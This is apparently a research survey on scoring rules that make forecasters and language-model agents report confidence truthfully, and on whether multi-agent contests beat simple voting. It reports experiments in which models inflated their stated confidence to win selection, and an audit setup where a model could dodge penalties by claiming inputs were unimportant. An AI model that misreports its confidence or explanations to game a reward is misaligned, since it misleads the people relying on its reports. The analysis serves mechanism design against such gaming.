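Forecasters can have another reason to mislead if someone acts on their forecasts. Suppose a doctor is choosing between surgery, which works for 50% of patients, and medication, which works for 25%. She asks a forecaster how likely each treatment is to work, chooses the one with the higher forecast, and rewards the forecaster according to the Brier score of its prediction for that treatment.

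If the forecaster is honest, the principal chooses surgery, which has an even chance of working, and the forecaster's expected score is 0.75. If it says that surgery works only 20% of the time, she chooses medication. An honest forecast of 0.25 for medication then has an expected score of about 0.81, because the outcome of medication is easier to predict. The forecaster therefore gains by steering her to the worse treatment.

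Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) takes this example, with a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, from Othman and Sandholm. They proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve the problem with a single forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. A rule that favored good outcomes might help, but the decision-maker would have to specify how much she valued each outcome.

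Hudson's solution is to ask at least two predictors and pay each one its score minus the average score of the others. For each treatment, the doctor believes whichever prediction is more favorable. Suppose one predictor is honest and the other considers lying:

- If the other predictor says that surgery works 20% of the time, the doctor still believes the honest figure of 50% and chooses surgery. The liar's expected payment is −(0.5 − 0.2)² = −0.09.
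- If it says that medication works 90% of the time, she chooses medication. The liar's expected payment is −(0.9 − 0.25)², or about −0.42.

If both predictors are honest, each expects a score of zero whichever treatment she chooses. An easier question raises both scores equally, so neither gains by steering her towards it. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and all the predictors are honest about it. They can't gain by lying about the other actions, but they may not lose by it either. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules like this one can guarantee this.

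With two predictors, the doctor could average their predictions instead of believing the more favorable one, if she judges treatments by expected utility. With three or more, a single honest predictor may be unable to outweigh the others in the average. Hudson restores the result by assuming that predictors can coordinate, or by having the decision-maker occasionally leave one out at random.

The proof also assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and the result can fail if one doesn't. Suppose medication works 45% of the time, but one predictor thinks the figure is 20%. Both know that surgery works 50% of the time. If the better-informed predictor is honest, the doctor chooses surgery and both predictors get zero. If it says that medication works 51% of the time, she chooses medication. Its error is then 0.06 and its rival's is 0.25, so it expects to receive 0.25² − 0.06²,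 or about 0.06. The better-informed predictor gains by steering her to the worse treatment because its forecast for that treatment is more accurate than its rival's.

Hudson leaves a theory of predictors with different information to future work, but reports encouraging experiments. They used small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and the training allowed a network to learn how its predictions affected the decision. Networks trained on their own score learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions, and their predictions across all actions became less accurate. This did not happen with networks trained on the zero-sum score. One version of this training gave the competing predictions different random disturbances, as a stand-in for different information, and it worked about as well. It also reduced manipulation in networks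 that had already learned it, faster than training that only removed the incentive to manipulate.

Joint scoring removes only the incentive to steer that comes from the score itself. If the medication's maker owned one of the predictors, that predictor would still overstate how well the medication works whenever the expected profit from doing so exceeded the expected loss in its score.

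## The case for paying agents to report confidence truthfully

A language-model agent has an incentive to misreport its confidence when the principal uses that confidence to select agents, just as a predictor owned by a drug's maker has an incentive to mislead. Zhou and colleagues argue that the principal should design its rewards to remove this incentive.

In the model, each agent has settled on an answer, believes that it is correct with probability *q*, and reports a confidence *r*. The principal selects the agents with the highest reports for a limited number of places, such as two slots for answers that will get further work. A selected agent also receives a selection benefit *b*, which could be exposure, future tasks or influence over the final decision.

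### Why a proper score is not enough

Suppose the principal pays each agent its Brier score multiplied by a weight η, and does nothing about the selection benefit. An agent that overstates its confidence by *d* lowers its expected payment by η*d*². If the overstatement lifts it above the cutoff for selection, it also gains *b*. Inflating therefore pays whenever

*b* > η*d*².

With a selection benefit of 0.1 and a weight of 1, an agent gains by inflating its report if its belief falls below the cutoff by less than √0.1, or about 0.32. For example, an agent with a belief of 0.45 would gain by reporting 0.71 if that displaced a rival reporting 0.70.

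A heavier weight narrows this range but never eliminates it. To shrink it from 0.32 to 0.032, the principal would have to multiply the weight by 100. An agent gets the whole benefit as soon as its report crosses the cutoff and loses almost nothing from a very small lie, so an agent close enough to the cutoff will always gain by crossing it.

The principal can't correct for exaggeration by subtracting a fixed amount from every report, because the amount of exaggeration can keep changing. Suppose two agents with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.7 compete for one place. If both are honest, the weaker agent can win by reporting 0.71. The stronger can respond with 0.72, and the reports can keep rising. Once winning requires a report above 0.92, the weaker agent does better by reporting 0.6 and losing. The stronger agent can then safely return to 0.7, and the cycle can begin again. No pair of fixed reports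 is a Nash equilibrium.

Even a principal who understands the agents' incentives can lose a lot. Arghal and colleagues estimated this loss in their delegation game, in which an agent earns a fee whenever the user hands it a task. The exaggeration they measured in a language model would eliminate 68% of the gains from delegation. About 71% of this loss came from information that the reports no longer contained, which even the most sophisticated user could not recover.

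The principal could also select an agent at random, with better odds for those reporting higher confidence. A small lie would then change an agent's chances only slightly, but the principal would sometimes pass over the best answer. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, find that this conflict is inherent, because the decision rule that maximizes the principal's welfare removes the score's guarantee of honesty.

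### Cancelling the benefit of selection

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, keeps the principal's decision rule and changes the payment. In his example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents the hall, so she has a reason to overstate the chance of rain.

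The mayor can pay her a proper score and deduct the value of the kickback whenever he rents the hall. Her total reward is then

(score − kickback) + kickback = score,

so she does best by reporting honestly. Boutilier calls such a payment a compensation rule. He proves that a rule makes honesty optimal, whatever the expert believes, only if it consists of a proper score minus the expert's own benefit from the decision.

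The forecaster doesn't need to know in advance how likely rain must be for the mayor to rent the hall. The mayor can promise to deduct the value to her of whatever he decides, as long as she can check his decision afterwards. Keeping his threshold secret without making this deduction would reduce her incentive to lie but not remove it, because she could still guess the threshold and act on that guess.

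The deduction may discourage her from taking part. Suppose the kickback is worth 0.8 and the mayor pays her Brier score with a weight of 1. If she thinks rain has an even chance, she expects a score of 0.75. If her forecast leads the mayor to rent the hall, she will owe him 0.05 on average. She might prefer to give no forecast and hope that he rents it anyway. To ensure she takes part, the mayor must make her total reward at least as large as what she could get from her preferred decision. This is expensive when their interests conflict strongly, so Boutilier recommends consulting experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests resemble the principal's.

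Zhou and colleagues apply the rule to language models by deducting *b* from each selected agent's payment and adding a Brier score based on audits. They call this version Compensated Proper Scoring and use it as their main comparison. If the principal knows *b* exactly, this scheme already makes honest reporting the best strategy for agents.

### Charging agents for the rivals they displace

APSM also gives a selected agent a credit if an audit finds its answer correct, and deducts a pivot charge for the value the other agents lose because that agent took part.

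Write *v* for the value of the agent's place, which is 0 if the principal doesn't select it, and *P* for its pivot charge. As before, *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *S* is the Brier score. The principal audits the answer with probability ε, and *z* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The payment is

−*b* − *P* + (*z*/ε)[*vy* + η*S*(*r*, *y*)],

where the deduction of *b* applies only to selected agents. Dividing by ε, as explained earlier, keeps the average payment the same as if the principal had audited everything.

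The principal calculates each agent's pivot charge from the agents' reports, before any audit. The charge is the highest total value the other agents could have had without this agent, minus the total value they have now. Each answer counts as the value of its place times its reported confidence. When there is a single place of value 1, the winner pays the highest report among its rivals and everyone else pays nothing. This resembles a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the winner's own bid doesn't affect the price it pays.

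With several places, an agent can also push others into less valuable ones. Suppose there are two places worth 1 and 0.63, and three agents report 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6:

- Without the top agent, the others would be worth 1 × 0.7 + 0.63 × 0.6 = 1.078. With it, they are worth 0.63 × 0.7 = 0.441, so it pays the difference of 0.637.
- The middle agent keeps only the lowest one out, so it pays 0.63 × 0.6 = 0.378.
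- The lowest agent displaces nobody and pays nothing.

### Why honesty is the best report under APSM

Zhou and colleagues prove that an agent's honest report gives it a strictly higher expected payoff than any other report, whatever the other agents report. With the Brier score, misreporting by *d* lowers its expected payoff by at least η*d*². The theorem assumes that each agent maximizes only its expected payoff in the current round.

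The selection benefit and the deduction cancel, which leaves the agent with an expected payoff of

*vq* + (value of the other agents' places, at their reports) − *H* + η × (expected Brier score),

where *H* is the value that the others could have had without the agent. Its report has no effect on *H*.

The first two terms add up to the total value of the selection, with the agent's own answer counted at its true belief *q*. The principal makes the selection with the highest total value according to the reports, so if the agent reports *q*, the principal maximizes exactly this sum. No other report can lead to a selection with a higher sum. The Brier score is also highest when the agent reports *q*, so an honest report maximizes every part of the payoff that the agent can influence.

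The Brier score is needed because many reports can lead to the same selection. Zhou and colleagues examined a case in which an agent's belief was 0.165. With only the pivot charge and audit credit, every report from 0.01 to 0.36 was equally good for the agent, so the Brier score was its only reason to report 0.165.

### One case under three payment rules

Suppose an agent believes its answer has a 0.6 chance of being correct, and its only rival reports 0.7. There is one place of value 1, the selection benefit is 0.1, and the weight on the Brier score is 1. The table shows the agent's expected payoff, including the selection benefit, from an honest report and from an inflated report of 0.75.

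| Payment rule | Report 0.60 | Report 0.75 | Change from inflating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score without compensation | 0.7600 | 0.8375 | +0.0775 |
| Compensated score | 0.7600 | 0.7375 | −0.0225 |
| APSM | 0.7600 | 0.6375 | −0.1225 |

Under all three rules, an agent that inflates its confidence lowers its expected Brier score by 0.15² = 0.0225. Without compensation, the selection benefit of 0.1 outweighs this loss. Compensation removes that benefit. Under APSM, the agent also receives an expected credit of 0.6 for its answer but incurs a pivot charge of 0.7. The additional net loss of 0.1 equals the expected value the principal loses by using the weaker answer.

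The difference between compensation and APSM matters most near the cutoff. If an agent's belief is *g* below the cutoff and the place has a value of 1, an agent that exaggerates just enough to cross it loses about η*g*² under compensation and *g* + η*g*² under APSM. When *g* is 0.01 and the weight η is 1, these losses are 0.0001 and 0.0101. An agent that calculates perfectly will report honestly under either scheme. The pivot charge and credit are useful for agents that make small mistakes when calculating their payoffs, because such mistakes are less likely to hide a loss of 0.0101 than one of 0.0001.

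### Auditing answers that the principal did not select

Zhou and colleagues' scheme fixes the probability of an audit before the agents report, and it audits unselected answers too. If it audited only selected answers, the compensated score would no longer reward honesty, even though those are the answers the principal uses. In the example above, an honest agent would lose to its rival and get nothing, while an agent that reported 0.75 would win and expect a score of 0.7375.

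The bias reverses if the principal expresses the Brier score as a penalty, with zero as the best result. An agent that believes 0.8 and faces a rival reporting 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.16 if it reported honestly and won, but it could avoid the penalty by reporting 0.69 and losing.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a similar problem with explanations in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. A model reports how much each part of its input influenced its answer, and a verifier checks some of these claims by changing one part at a time to see whether the answer changes. The checks are noisy, so honest reports are penalized too. If changing a part would alter the answer half the time and the verifier tries it three times, an honest report of 0.5 incurs an average penalty of about 0.083. If the verifier mostly checks the parts the model calls important,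 the model can escape this penalty by calling everything unimportant.

In a simulation, an agent always chose the report with the best expected payoff. When the chance of an audit was proportional to reported importance, the agent reported zero importance for 36.9% of the parts. It reported every part truthfully when audits were assigned without regard to its reports, and about 98% of the parts truthfully when only 10% of the audit budget was assigned that way.

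This suggests that a principal could direct most of its audits at selected answers, as long as every answer had some chance of an audit. APSM could also allow more audits of confident answers, because it divides each payment by the probability of an audit. If the principal used the probability that applied to each answer, the expected payment would stay correct, though payments for rarely audited answers would vary more.

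### What the language models did themselves

Zhou and colleagues tested agents on 200 web-retrieval queries. Six agents competed on each query: two copies each of Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The principal selected two to supply documents. In the experiment mentioned earlier, they froze each agent's initial confidence as a stand-in for its belief, then varied only the payoff described to the model.

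When the description rewarded selection alone, the average increase was 0.218, enough to take 95.8% of the eligible agents across the cutoff. When the description also included the Brier score, the average increase fell to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed.

This experiment gave agents a very strong incentive to exaggerate, because the selection benefit was 1, as large as the whole range of the Brier score, and the weight was also 1. By the condition above, an agent that knew the cutoff and maximized its payoff would have crossed it every time, however far below it started. The models exaggerated less than this theory predicts, and they might exaggerate even less for a benefit of 0.1, which the experiment did not test.

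The models' confidence also changed without any incentive, moving by an average of 0.185 from the initial figure when they were asked again in neutral terms. Zhou and colleagues allow for this by measuring inflation against the neutral answers, but the instability raises doubts about treating the initial figure as the agent's belief.

A second experiment gave the models a tool that listed the expected payoff of every report they could make. The tool didn't point out the best report, and the models still chose what to submit. The table compares the reports with the frozen beliefs. In a matching selection, the principal chose the same agents, in the same order, as it would have from those beliefs.

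| Payment rule | Average distance from belief | Crossed the cutoff | Chose the highest payoff | Matching selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score without compensation | 0.325 | 75.3% | 78.3% | 0% |
| Compensated score | 0.007 | 2.1% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| APSM | 0.014 | 0.8% | 86.7% | 85.5% |

Without compensation, more agents crossed the cutoff than in the first experiment, which suggests that some agents held back there because they had not worked out the payoffs. Both compensated rules nearly eliminated the exaggeration.

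APSM did not outperform the simpler rule overall. Fewer agents crossed the cutoff under APSM, and their reports were slightly better forecasts, with an average squared error of 0.403 against 0.412. But the simpler rule produced matching selections more often, by 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 12.5). APSM punishes mistakes more heavily, but the models also made more of them under it, finding the report with the highest payoff less often. This probably explains much of the difference and limits the benefit of the heavier penalty.

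These results show that language models can usually follow an incentive when someone else has done the arithmetic. The models only had to find the largest number in a list, not work out why an honest report was in their interest.

### What an optimizer did for them

In the rest of the experiments, a program chose the reports instead of a language model. It took each agent's frozen belief, calculated the expected payoff of every allowed report and submitted the best one. Zhou and colleagues call this controlled replay and say it is not evidence of how models behave without help.

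On the web queries, the program's reports differed from the beliefs by an average of 0.354 under the uncompensated Brier score and 0.001 under APSM. The quality of the top five documents, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.328 to 0.452. Selecting agents directly by their beliefs would have given 0.453.

The other replay used 50 faults in PostgreSQL, a database system. Six specialist agents investigated different possible causes and exchanged findings over two rounds, and the principal forwarded the diagnoses from two of them. APSM raised the success rate of these two diagnoses from 62.7% to 90.7%. For faults with two causes, the success rate of the top-ranked diagnosis rose from 48% to 100%.

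These gains measure how much strategic reports could damage the principal's decisions, but they give little evidence about whether APSM would prevent that damage in practice. The theorem guarantees that an honest report has the highest payoff, and the program could always choose that report, so it was bound to choose it, apart from details such as ties. The simpler compensated score did equally well on the database faults.

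APSM's advantage appeared when the program miscalculated payoffs. Zhou and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the payoffs it calculated for the web queries. The errors changed the selection 18.6% of the time under the compensated score and 11.2% under APSM. Raising the compensated score's weight on the Brier score from 1 to about 8 removed this difference, but it makes the score payments eight times as large and multiplies the variance that audits add to them by 64.

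This advantage is hard to reconcile with the tool experiment, in which real models produced fewer matching selections under APSM. Their mistakes evidently did not resemble small random errors in a calculation. A model that misreads a table or defaults to a familiar number may make errors that a larger penalty doesn't prevent.

### Honest reports of poor beliefs

Paying agents to report their confidence truthfully shows the principal what they believe, but those beliefs may be inaccurate. On the web queries, the initial beliefs had an average squared error of 0.414. An agent that reported 0.5 for every answer would have had an error of only 0.25.

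The agents' beliefs also differed in accuracy. DeepSeek's had an average squared error of 0.138, compared with 0.528 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.575 for the larger. A well-calibrated agent can still lose to an overconfident one when both report honestly. If one agent reports 0.6 for an answer that has a 0.6 chance of being correct, and another sincerely reports 0.9 for an answer that has a 0.4 chance, the principal will select the second. Under APSM, the overconfident agent would then incur a pivot charge of 0.6 but receive an expected credit of only 0.4. Its expected Brier score would also be 0.51, instead of the 0.76 it would get by reporting 0.4. The principal could eventually learn from such results, but Zhou and colleagues' mechanism treats every round separately.

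Better calibration doesn't necessarily lead to better selections. Zhou and colleagues had the agents revise their beliefs through collaborative calibration, which reduced the average squared error from 0.414 to 0.198. But selecting agents by the revised beliefs lowered document quality from 0.453 to 0.364. A principal needs confidence reports that distinguish good answers from bad ones. If half of all answers are correct and every agent reports 0.5, the reports are perfectly calibrated but don't help the principal choose among the answers. In the replay, APSM preserved the revised beliefs exactly, along with the poorer selections they produced.

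### When the principal misjudges the selection benefit

Both compensated rules need the right value of *b*. Suppose being selected is worth 1 to an agent but the principal deducts only 0.95. The agent still gains 0.05 from being selected, so it may still have a reason to inflate its report. Under the compensated score with a weight of 1, this happens when the agent is less than √0.05, or about 0.22, below the cutoff. Under APSM, with a place worth 1, the range is only about 0.05. If the principal deducts too much, being selected leaves an agent worse off, and an agent just above the cutoff gains by reporting just below it.

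Zhou and colleagues tested 5% errors in the benefit in their replay of the web queries. Both rules had led to a matching selection every time when the benefit was correct, but with the error the rate fell to 46.5% under APSM and about 15% under the compensated score.

The rate of matching selections may exaggerate the harm, however, because some mismatches are between answers that are almost equally promising. Boutilier uses this fact to bound the damage. If the principal knows each of the expert's benefits to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. The limit falls to δ if the principal always uses the same point in the range, such as the midpoint. A steeper score then limits how far the expert will stray from the truth. A lie matters only if it changes the principal's decision, and the principal is nearly indifferent close to the point where its decision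 changes, so small lies can do it only a little harm.

These bounds are useful when the principal controls the benefit, as it does when it awards a fixed number of future tasks, but less useful when the benefit comes from elsewhere. For example, a company whose model wins a task may gain customers, data or a reputation that the principal cannot measure. Zhou and colleagues exclude such benefits, and prove that any uncompensated benefit, however small, gives some agent near the cutoff a reason to inflate its reported confidence.

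### Luck, risk and collusion

Rare audits make individual payments depend heavily on luck. Suppose an agent honestly reports 0.8 and beats a rival that reports 0.7 for a place of value 1. The selection benefit is 0.1, the weight is 1 and the principal audits one answer in ten. The agent always pays 0.1 in compensation and 0.7 as a pivot charge. What it receives depends on the audit:

| Result | Probability | Net payment to the agent |
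|---|---|---|
| No audit | 90% | −0.8 |
| Audit finds the answer correct | 8% | +18.8 |
| Audit finds the answer wrong | 2% | +2.8 |

The average is 0.84, the same as under full auditing, but the agent usually has to pay for the place and gets nothing back. In Zhou and colleagues' replays, auditing one answer in ten instead of all of them multiplied the variance of payments by 15.4 on the web queries and by 30.1 on the database faults. In more than half the cases, the principal audited none of the six agents.

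*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a score that is proper for a risk-neutral agent, which cares only about its average payment, may not be proper for one that dislikes risk. For instance, if an agent's utility is the square root of its payment and the principal pays it a plain Brier score, an agent with a belief of 0.8 does best by reporting about 0.74, because a more moderate report narrows the gap between its payments for right and wrong answers. A principal that knew the agent's utility function could fix this by paying the square of the score, so that the agent's utility would equal the score itself. But nobody has established a utility function for a language model.

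The theorem also considers each agent separately, so it doesn't rule out collusion. Suppose the same company owns both agents in the last example. The losing agent's true confidence is 0.7. If it reports 0.5 instead, its expected Brier score falls by 0.04, but the winner's pivot charge falls from 0.7 to 0.5, so the company gains 0.16 overall. The simpler compensated score doesn't have this weakness, because once it cancels the selection benefit, no agent's total payoff depends on another agent's report.

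Neither rule balances the principal's budget. With a weight of 1, an honest agent always expects a Brier score of at least 0.75, so six agents would cost the principal at least 4.5 per question before deductions and charges. The principal could subtract a fixed amount from every payment without affecting honesty, but agents that are free to leave might then refuse to take part. Boutilier considers a market in which experts revise one another's forecasts in turn, and sees no general way to avoid a subsidy that grows in proportion to the number of experts.

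Finally, the guarantee applies only after each agent has fixed its answer, so it does not cover agents that choose an answer with the payment in mind. The compensated score gives such an agent no reason to prefer a correct answer, and could reward a deliberately wrong one. The principal must also be able to check whether an answer is correct. For a database fault, it can repair the suspected cause and see whether the fault disappears, but many tasks that people give language models have no comparable test.

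## Does competition raise accuracy, or does extra sampling?

Truthful confidence can help a principal choose among answers, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate. The claim that competition makes them more accurate rests mainly on Zhu and colleagues' experiments with their scheme, ALIGN, which scored higher than every baseline they tried. But ALIGN used far more computation than a simple vote, and the agents barely improved during the contest.

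### The main experiment

The agents were Mistral 8B, Zephyr 7B and Phi-3 Mini, three small open models from 2023 or 2024. Each generated candidates through 16 roll-outs of tree search, and the agents then competed for up to 20 rounds. Zhu and colleagues name the principal as Qwen2.5 7B in their list of models but as Llama 2 7B in their implementation details. The results probably come from Qwen, because they present Llama 2 as its replacement in a later experiment.

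They used three sets of problems: MATH, which has competition problems; GSM8K, which has about 1,300 grade-school word problems in its test set; and GSM-Hard, which puts larger numbers into GSM8K's problems. They compared ALIGN with four baselines:

- A few-shot prompt shows a model some worked examples and takes one answer.
- Self-consistency takes the most common of 16 sampled answers.
- The principal answers the problem alone.
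- A simplified version of a method called rStar has the principal check and score the answers that the agents submit, without rewarding the agents.

The table gives the percentage of problems that each method answered correctly.

| Method | MATH | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | 8.0 | 40.4 | 17.7 |
| Principal alone | 10.2 | 33.5 | 15.6 |
| Vote of 16 samples | 13.2 | 62.8 | 24.1 |
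| rStar | 33.0 | 57.1 | 22.8 |
| ALIGN | 34.8 | 64.3 | 24.6 |

ALIGN beat rStar, the strongest baseline on MATH, by 1.8 percentage points. The vote was the strongest baseline on the other two datasets, and ALIGN beat it by 1.5 points on GSM8K and 0.5 on GSM-Hard.

ALIGN's lead over the vote is much larger on MATH, at 21.6 points, but rStar, which has no contest, leads the vote by 19.8 points. Each agent also scored between 28.8% and 30.4% on MATH before the contest began, more than twice the vote's score. Tree search is the most likely reason, though Zhu and colleagues don't specify which model produced the answers for the vote.

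### Did the agents get better?

If competition encourages agents to submit better answers, each agent's own accuracy should rise during the contest. Zhu and colleagues measured this directly.

| Problem set | Mistral, before → after | Zephyr, before → after | Phi, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 30.4 → 32.6 | 28.8 → 29.4 | 29.6 → 30.6 |
| GSM8K | 56.8 → 57.4 | 60.2 → 60.1 | 55.8 → 56.4 |
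| GSM-Hard | 23.4 → 23.7 | 19.3 → 19.5 | 23.9 → 24.4 |

Accuracy rose by about 0.7 points on average. Mistral had the largest gain, 2.2 points on MATH, while Zephyr, the strongest agent on GSM8K, got very slightly worse on that benchmark. Phi was the weakest agent on GSM8K, although Zhu and colleagues cite its result there as an example of a pattern they see, in which the initially stronger agent gains most.

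On GSM8K, ALIGN's final answers were 4.1 points more accurate than those of the best agent before the contest, although no agent had improved by more than 0.6 points. Most of the gain therefore probably came from choosing well among three agents' answers. Selection using the principal's scores worked less well in rStar, where the result was less accurate than Zephyr's own answers. ALIGN may have done better because the principal judged the agents' answers repeatedly over many rounds, which would average out some of its errors. That benefit would come from extra judging and wouldn't require the agents to respond to a reward.

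Even the agents' small improvement could be explained without the principal. At the start, an agent is equally likely to submit any of its candidates. If Zhu and colleagues measured the "before" accuracy at that point, an agent could improve just by shifting towards its most frequent answer.

### How much could be chance

Zhu and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but the number of questions gives a rough idea of the sampling error. With 1,300 questions, a score of 64.3% has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.6 points. The margin for the difference between two methods can be smaller when both answer the same questions, because only questions that exactly one method gets right affect the difference. ALIGN's 1.5-point lead over the vote on GSM8K amounts to about 20 questions. This lead would be statistically significant only if such questions made up less than about 8% of the total.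 For two methods that each fail on more than a third of the questions, the share could easily be higher.

The margins are wider on MATH. Every MATH percentage in the main experiment is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests a set of 500 problems. If so, ALIGN leads rStar by nine problems. ALIGN came first on all three sets, which is mildly encouraging, but GSM-Hard reuses GSM8K's problems, so it adds less evidence than a separate set would.

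### Three copies of one model

When three copies of Mistral competed on MATH at different temperatures, each copy improved by 0.6 to 1 point. ALIGN's final score was 34.4%, compared with 33.0% for rStar and 13.2% for the vote.

They conclude that neither the variety of models nor the number of candidates explains the gains by itself. ALIGN still came first when the agents were all copies of one model, which supports the claim about variety, though it beat the best copy's initial score by only one point. The experiment can't support the claim about the number of candidates, because it didn't vary that number or give a baseline the same number. rStar also scored exactly 33.0% with both sets of agents, which is odd because its score should depend on what the agents submit. They may have reused the earlier figure.

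### A different principal

Another experiment used Llama 2 7B as the principal, with 300 questions from each set. Zhu and colleagues describe the agents as unchanged, but they list Falcon instead of Phi in their MATH results.

| | MATH | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before → after | 31.4 → 33.1 | 39.0 → 39.3 | 27.2 → 27.5 |
| Zephyr, before → after | 28.4 → 28.8 | 60.7 → 61.0 | 22.2 → 21.9 |
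| Third agent, before → after | 18.7 → 16.1 (Falcon) | 58.7 → 61.7 (Phi) | 30.3 → 31.2 (Phi) |
| rStar | 26.8 | 50.0 | 28.1 |
| ALIGN | 29.1 | 60.3 | 29.4 |

ALIGN beat rStar by 2.3, 10.3 and 1.3 points, and Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the scheme works with different principals. With 300 questions, the margin of error on a single score is about ±5 points, so only the 10.3-point difference, on GSM8K, is clearly larger than chance would explain.

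On all three sets, however, ALIGN's final answers were less accurate than those of the best single agent before the contest. On MATH, Mistral alone scored 31.4%, while a contest that included Falcon scored 29.1%. A user would need to know which agent was best, but could find out by testing them on a small set of problems with known answers. Falcon's accuracy fell by 2.6 points, or about eight questions.

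Some of these figures are hard to explain. Mistral scored 56.8% on GSM8K before the contest in the main experiment but 39.0% here. The principal should not affect an agent's accuracy before the contest, and random sampling of 300 questions would almost never cause a drop this large. Also, a score of 29.1% on 300 questions would require 87.3 correct answers, so the scores must either average several runs or come from a different number of questions.

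### What the candidates cost

ALIGN's agents used far more computation than the vote. On GSM8K, the three agents together needed about 275 model calls and 490,000 tokens per question to generate their candidates, while the vote used 16 samples. A call during tree search may produce only part of a solution, so tokens are a better measure than calls. Zhu and colleagues don't report the vote's tokens. If each solution took 300 tokens, the vote would have used 4,800, or about 1% of what ALIGN's agents used.

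*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a rule for such comparisons. A comparison with a baseline can show that a multi-agent method brings a real gain only if the baseline used at least as much computation and still did worse. A baseline that used less computation can show only that there is no real gain, by doing at least as well. Under this rule, ALIGN's 1.5-point lead on GSM8K is inconclusive, because a vote using the same amount of computation might have closed the gap.

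A fair test would generate the candidates once and then apply several selection rules to them:

- The principal chooses once among the agents' most frequent answers.
- The agents compete for a reward based on rank alone.
- The agents compete for a reward based on confidence alone.
- The agents compete for ALIGN's product of the two.

If the first rule did as well as the last, the contest would be unnecessary. If confidence alone did as well, the agents would not need the principal's feedback. Comparing the principal with a vote over all the agents' candidates would show whether the principal adds anything. Zhu and colleagues report none of these comparisons, although rStar comes close to the first. They would take little extra computation, because most of it goes into generating the candidates. No independent replication of ALIGN seems to have appeared.

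### What the checks of the assumptions can show

Zhu and colleagues' checks of their theory's assumptions do not fill this gap. On about 89% to 98% of problems, they found no candidate that both the agent and the principal would prefer to the one the agent chose. But an agent can pass this check without any strategy. It passes automatically if all its attempts give the same answer. If it has two different answers and its preferences are unrelated to the principal's, it will pass 75% of the time by choosing at random. Without the pass rate for random choices, it isn't clear how much the contest contributed.

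The correlations between the principal's scores and the agents' self-consistency are modest on average but vary a lot. The correlation was positive on more than 91% of MATH problems for every agent, but on only 66% of GSM8K problems for Phi. Neither check uses the correct answers, so both would look just as good if the principal and the agents made the same mistakes.

The experiments used models of similar size but did not otherwise test the assumption that the agents are alike. That assumption looks doubtful in the second experiment, where Zephyr solved 60.7% of the GSM8K problems and Mistral solved 39.0%.

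### Other multi-agent methods at equal cost

Studies of other multi-agent methods suggest that extra computation often explains their gains. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed nine published studies. Multi-agent methods beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they did not beat a set of independent samples. Across the 474 comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, the multi-agent methods were on average 4.2 points less accurate than the baseline. Six of the nine studies set out to question multi-agent methods, so these results describe those studies rather than the whole field.

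In one of the studies, whether debate appears to improve accuracy depends on the baseline. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. But a simple vote on the same five agents' first answers, given before the debate, reached 74.7%.

The debating agents in that study read one another's arguments, which ALIGN's agents do not. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tests a design closer to ALIGN's, in which several workers answer independently and a judge picks the best answer. The study gave one model and several multi-agent designs, including this one, the same budget of thinking tokens to answer questions that required combining several facts. With 500 thinking tokens, the design with a judge was right 31% of the time on average, compared with 39% for a single attempt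 by one model. The single attempt was more accurate on all eight combinations of model and question set.

The workers had to split the budget, so each could think less, and none was rewarded for winning. The result shows that picking from several short attempts can be worse than making one longer attempt, but not that a contest is useless. Tran and Kiela also warn that token limits do not reliably control how much the Gemini models think.

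*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that multi-agent methods are more efficient than single-agent ones when each uses its best settings for a given budget. The best results came from mixture-of-agents, in which one model reads several models' answers and combines them. But when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested Llama 3.1 8B on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions, mixture-of-agents was 7.2 points less accurate than a vote with the same number of tokens (95% interval 2.8 to 11.8). Debate was 1.5 points less accurate than the vote, but the interval ran from 6.5 points worse to 3.5 points better.

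Several agents can also save time by working in parallel. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to act as a manager and up to eight specialists who all share one reward. The team beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. With the same number of output tokens, a single agent that thought for longer achieved about four fifths of that gain, and selecting from eight independent attempts scored about the same as the team. However, the researchers estimate that the team was about three times as fast as the single agent and nearly twice as fast as the independent attempts.

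### Competitive and cooperative rewards

*Avalon-M1* gave its team a cooperative reward but had no competing team for comparison. Two studies of debate compare cooperation and competition more directly, and competition does worse in both.

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate whether another model's response contained an error. Competitive debaters each tried to convince a judge of an assigned position, while collaborative debaters added missing evidence and conceded correct points. The researchers measured accuracy with the F2 score, which gives extra weight to catching every error. For four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model working alone. Collaborative debate was the only version that improved on the stronger model on average, and the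 researchers report that it also beat sampling from a single model at the same token budget.

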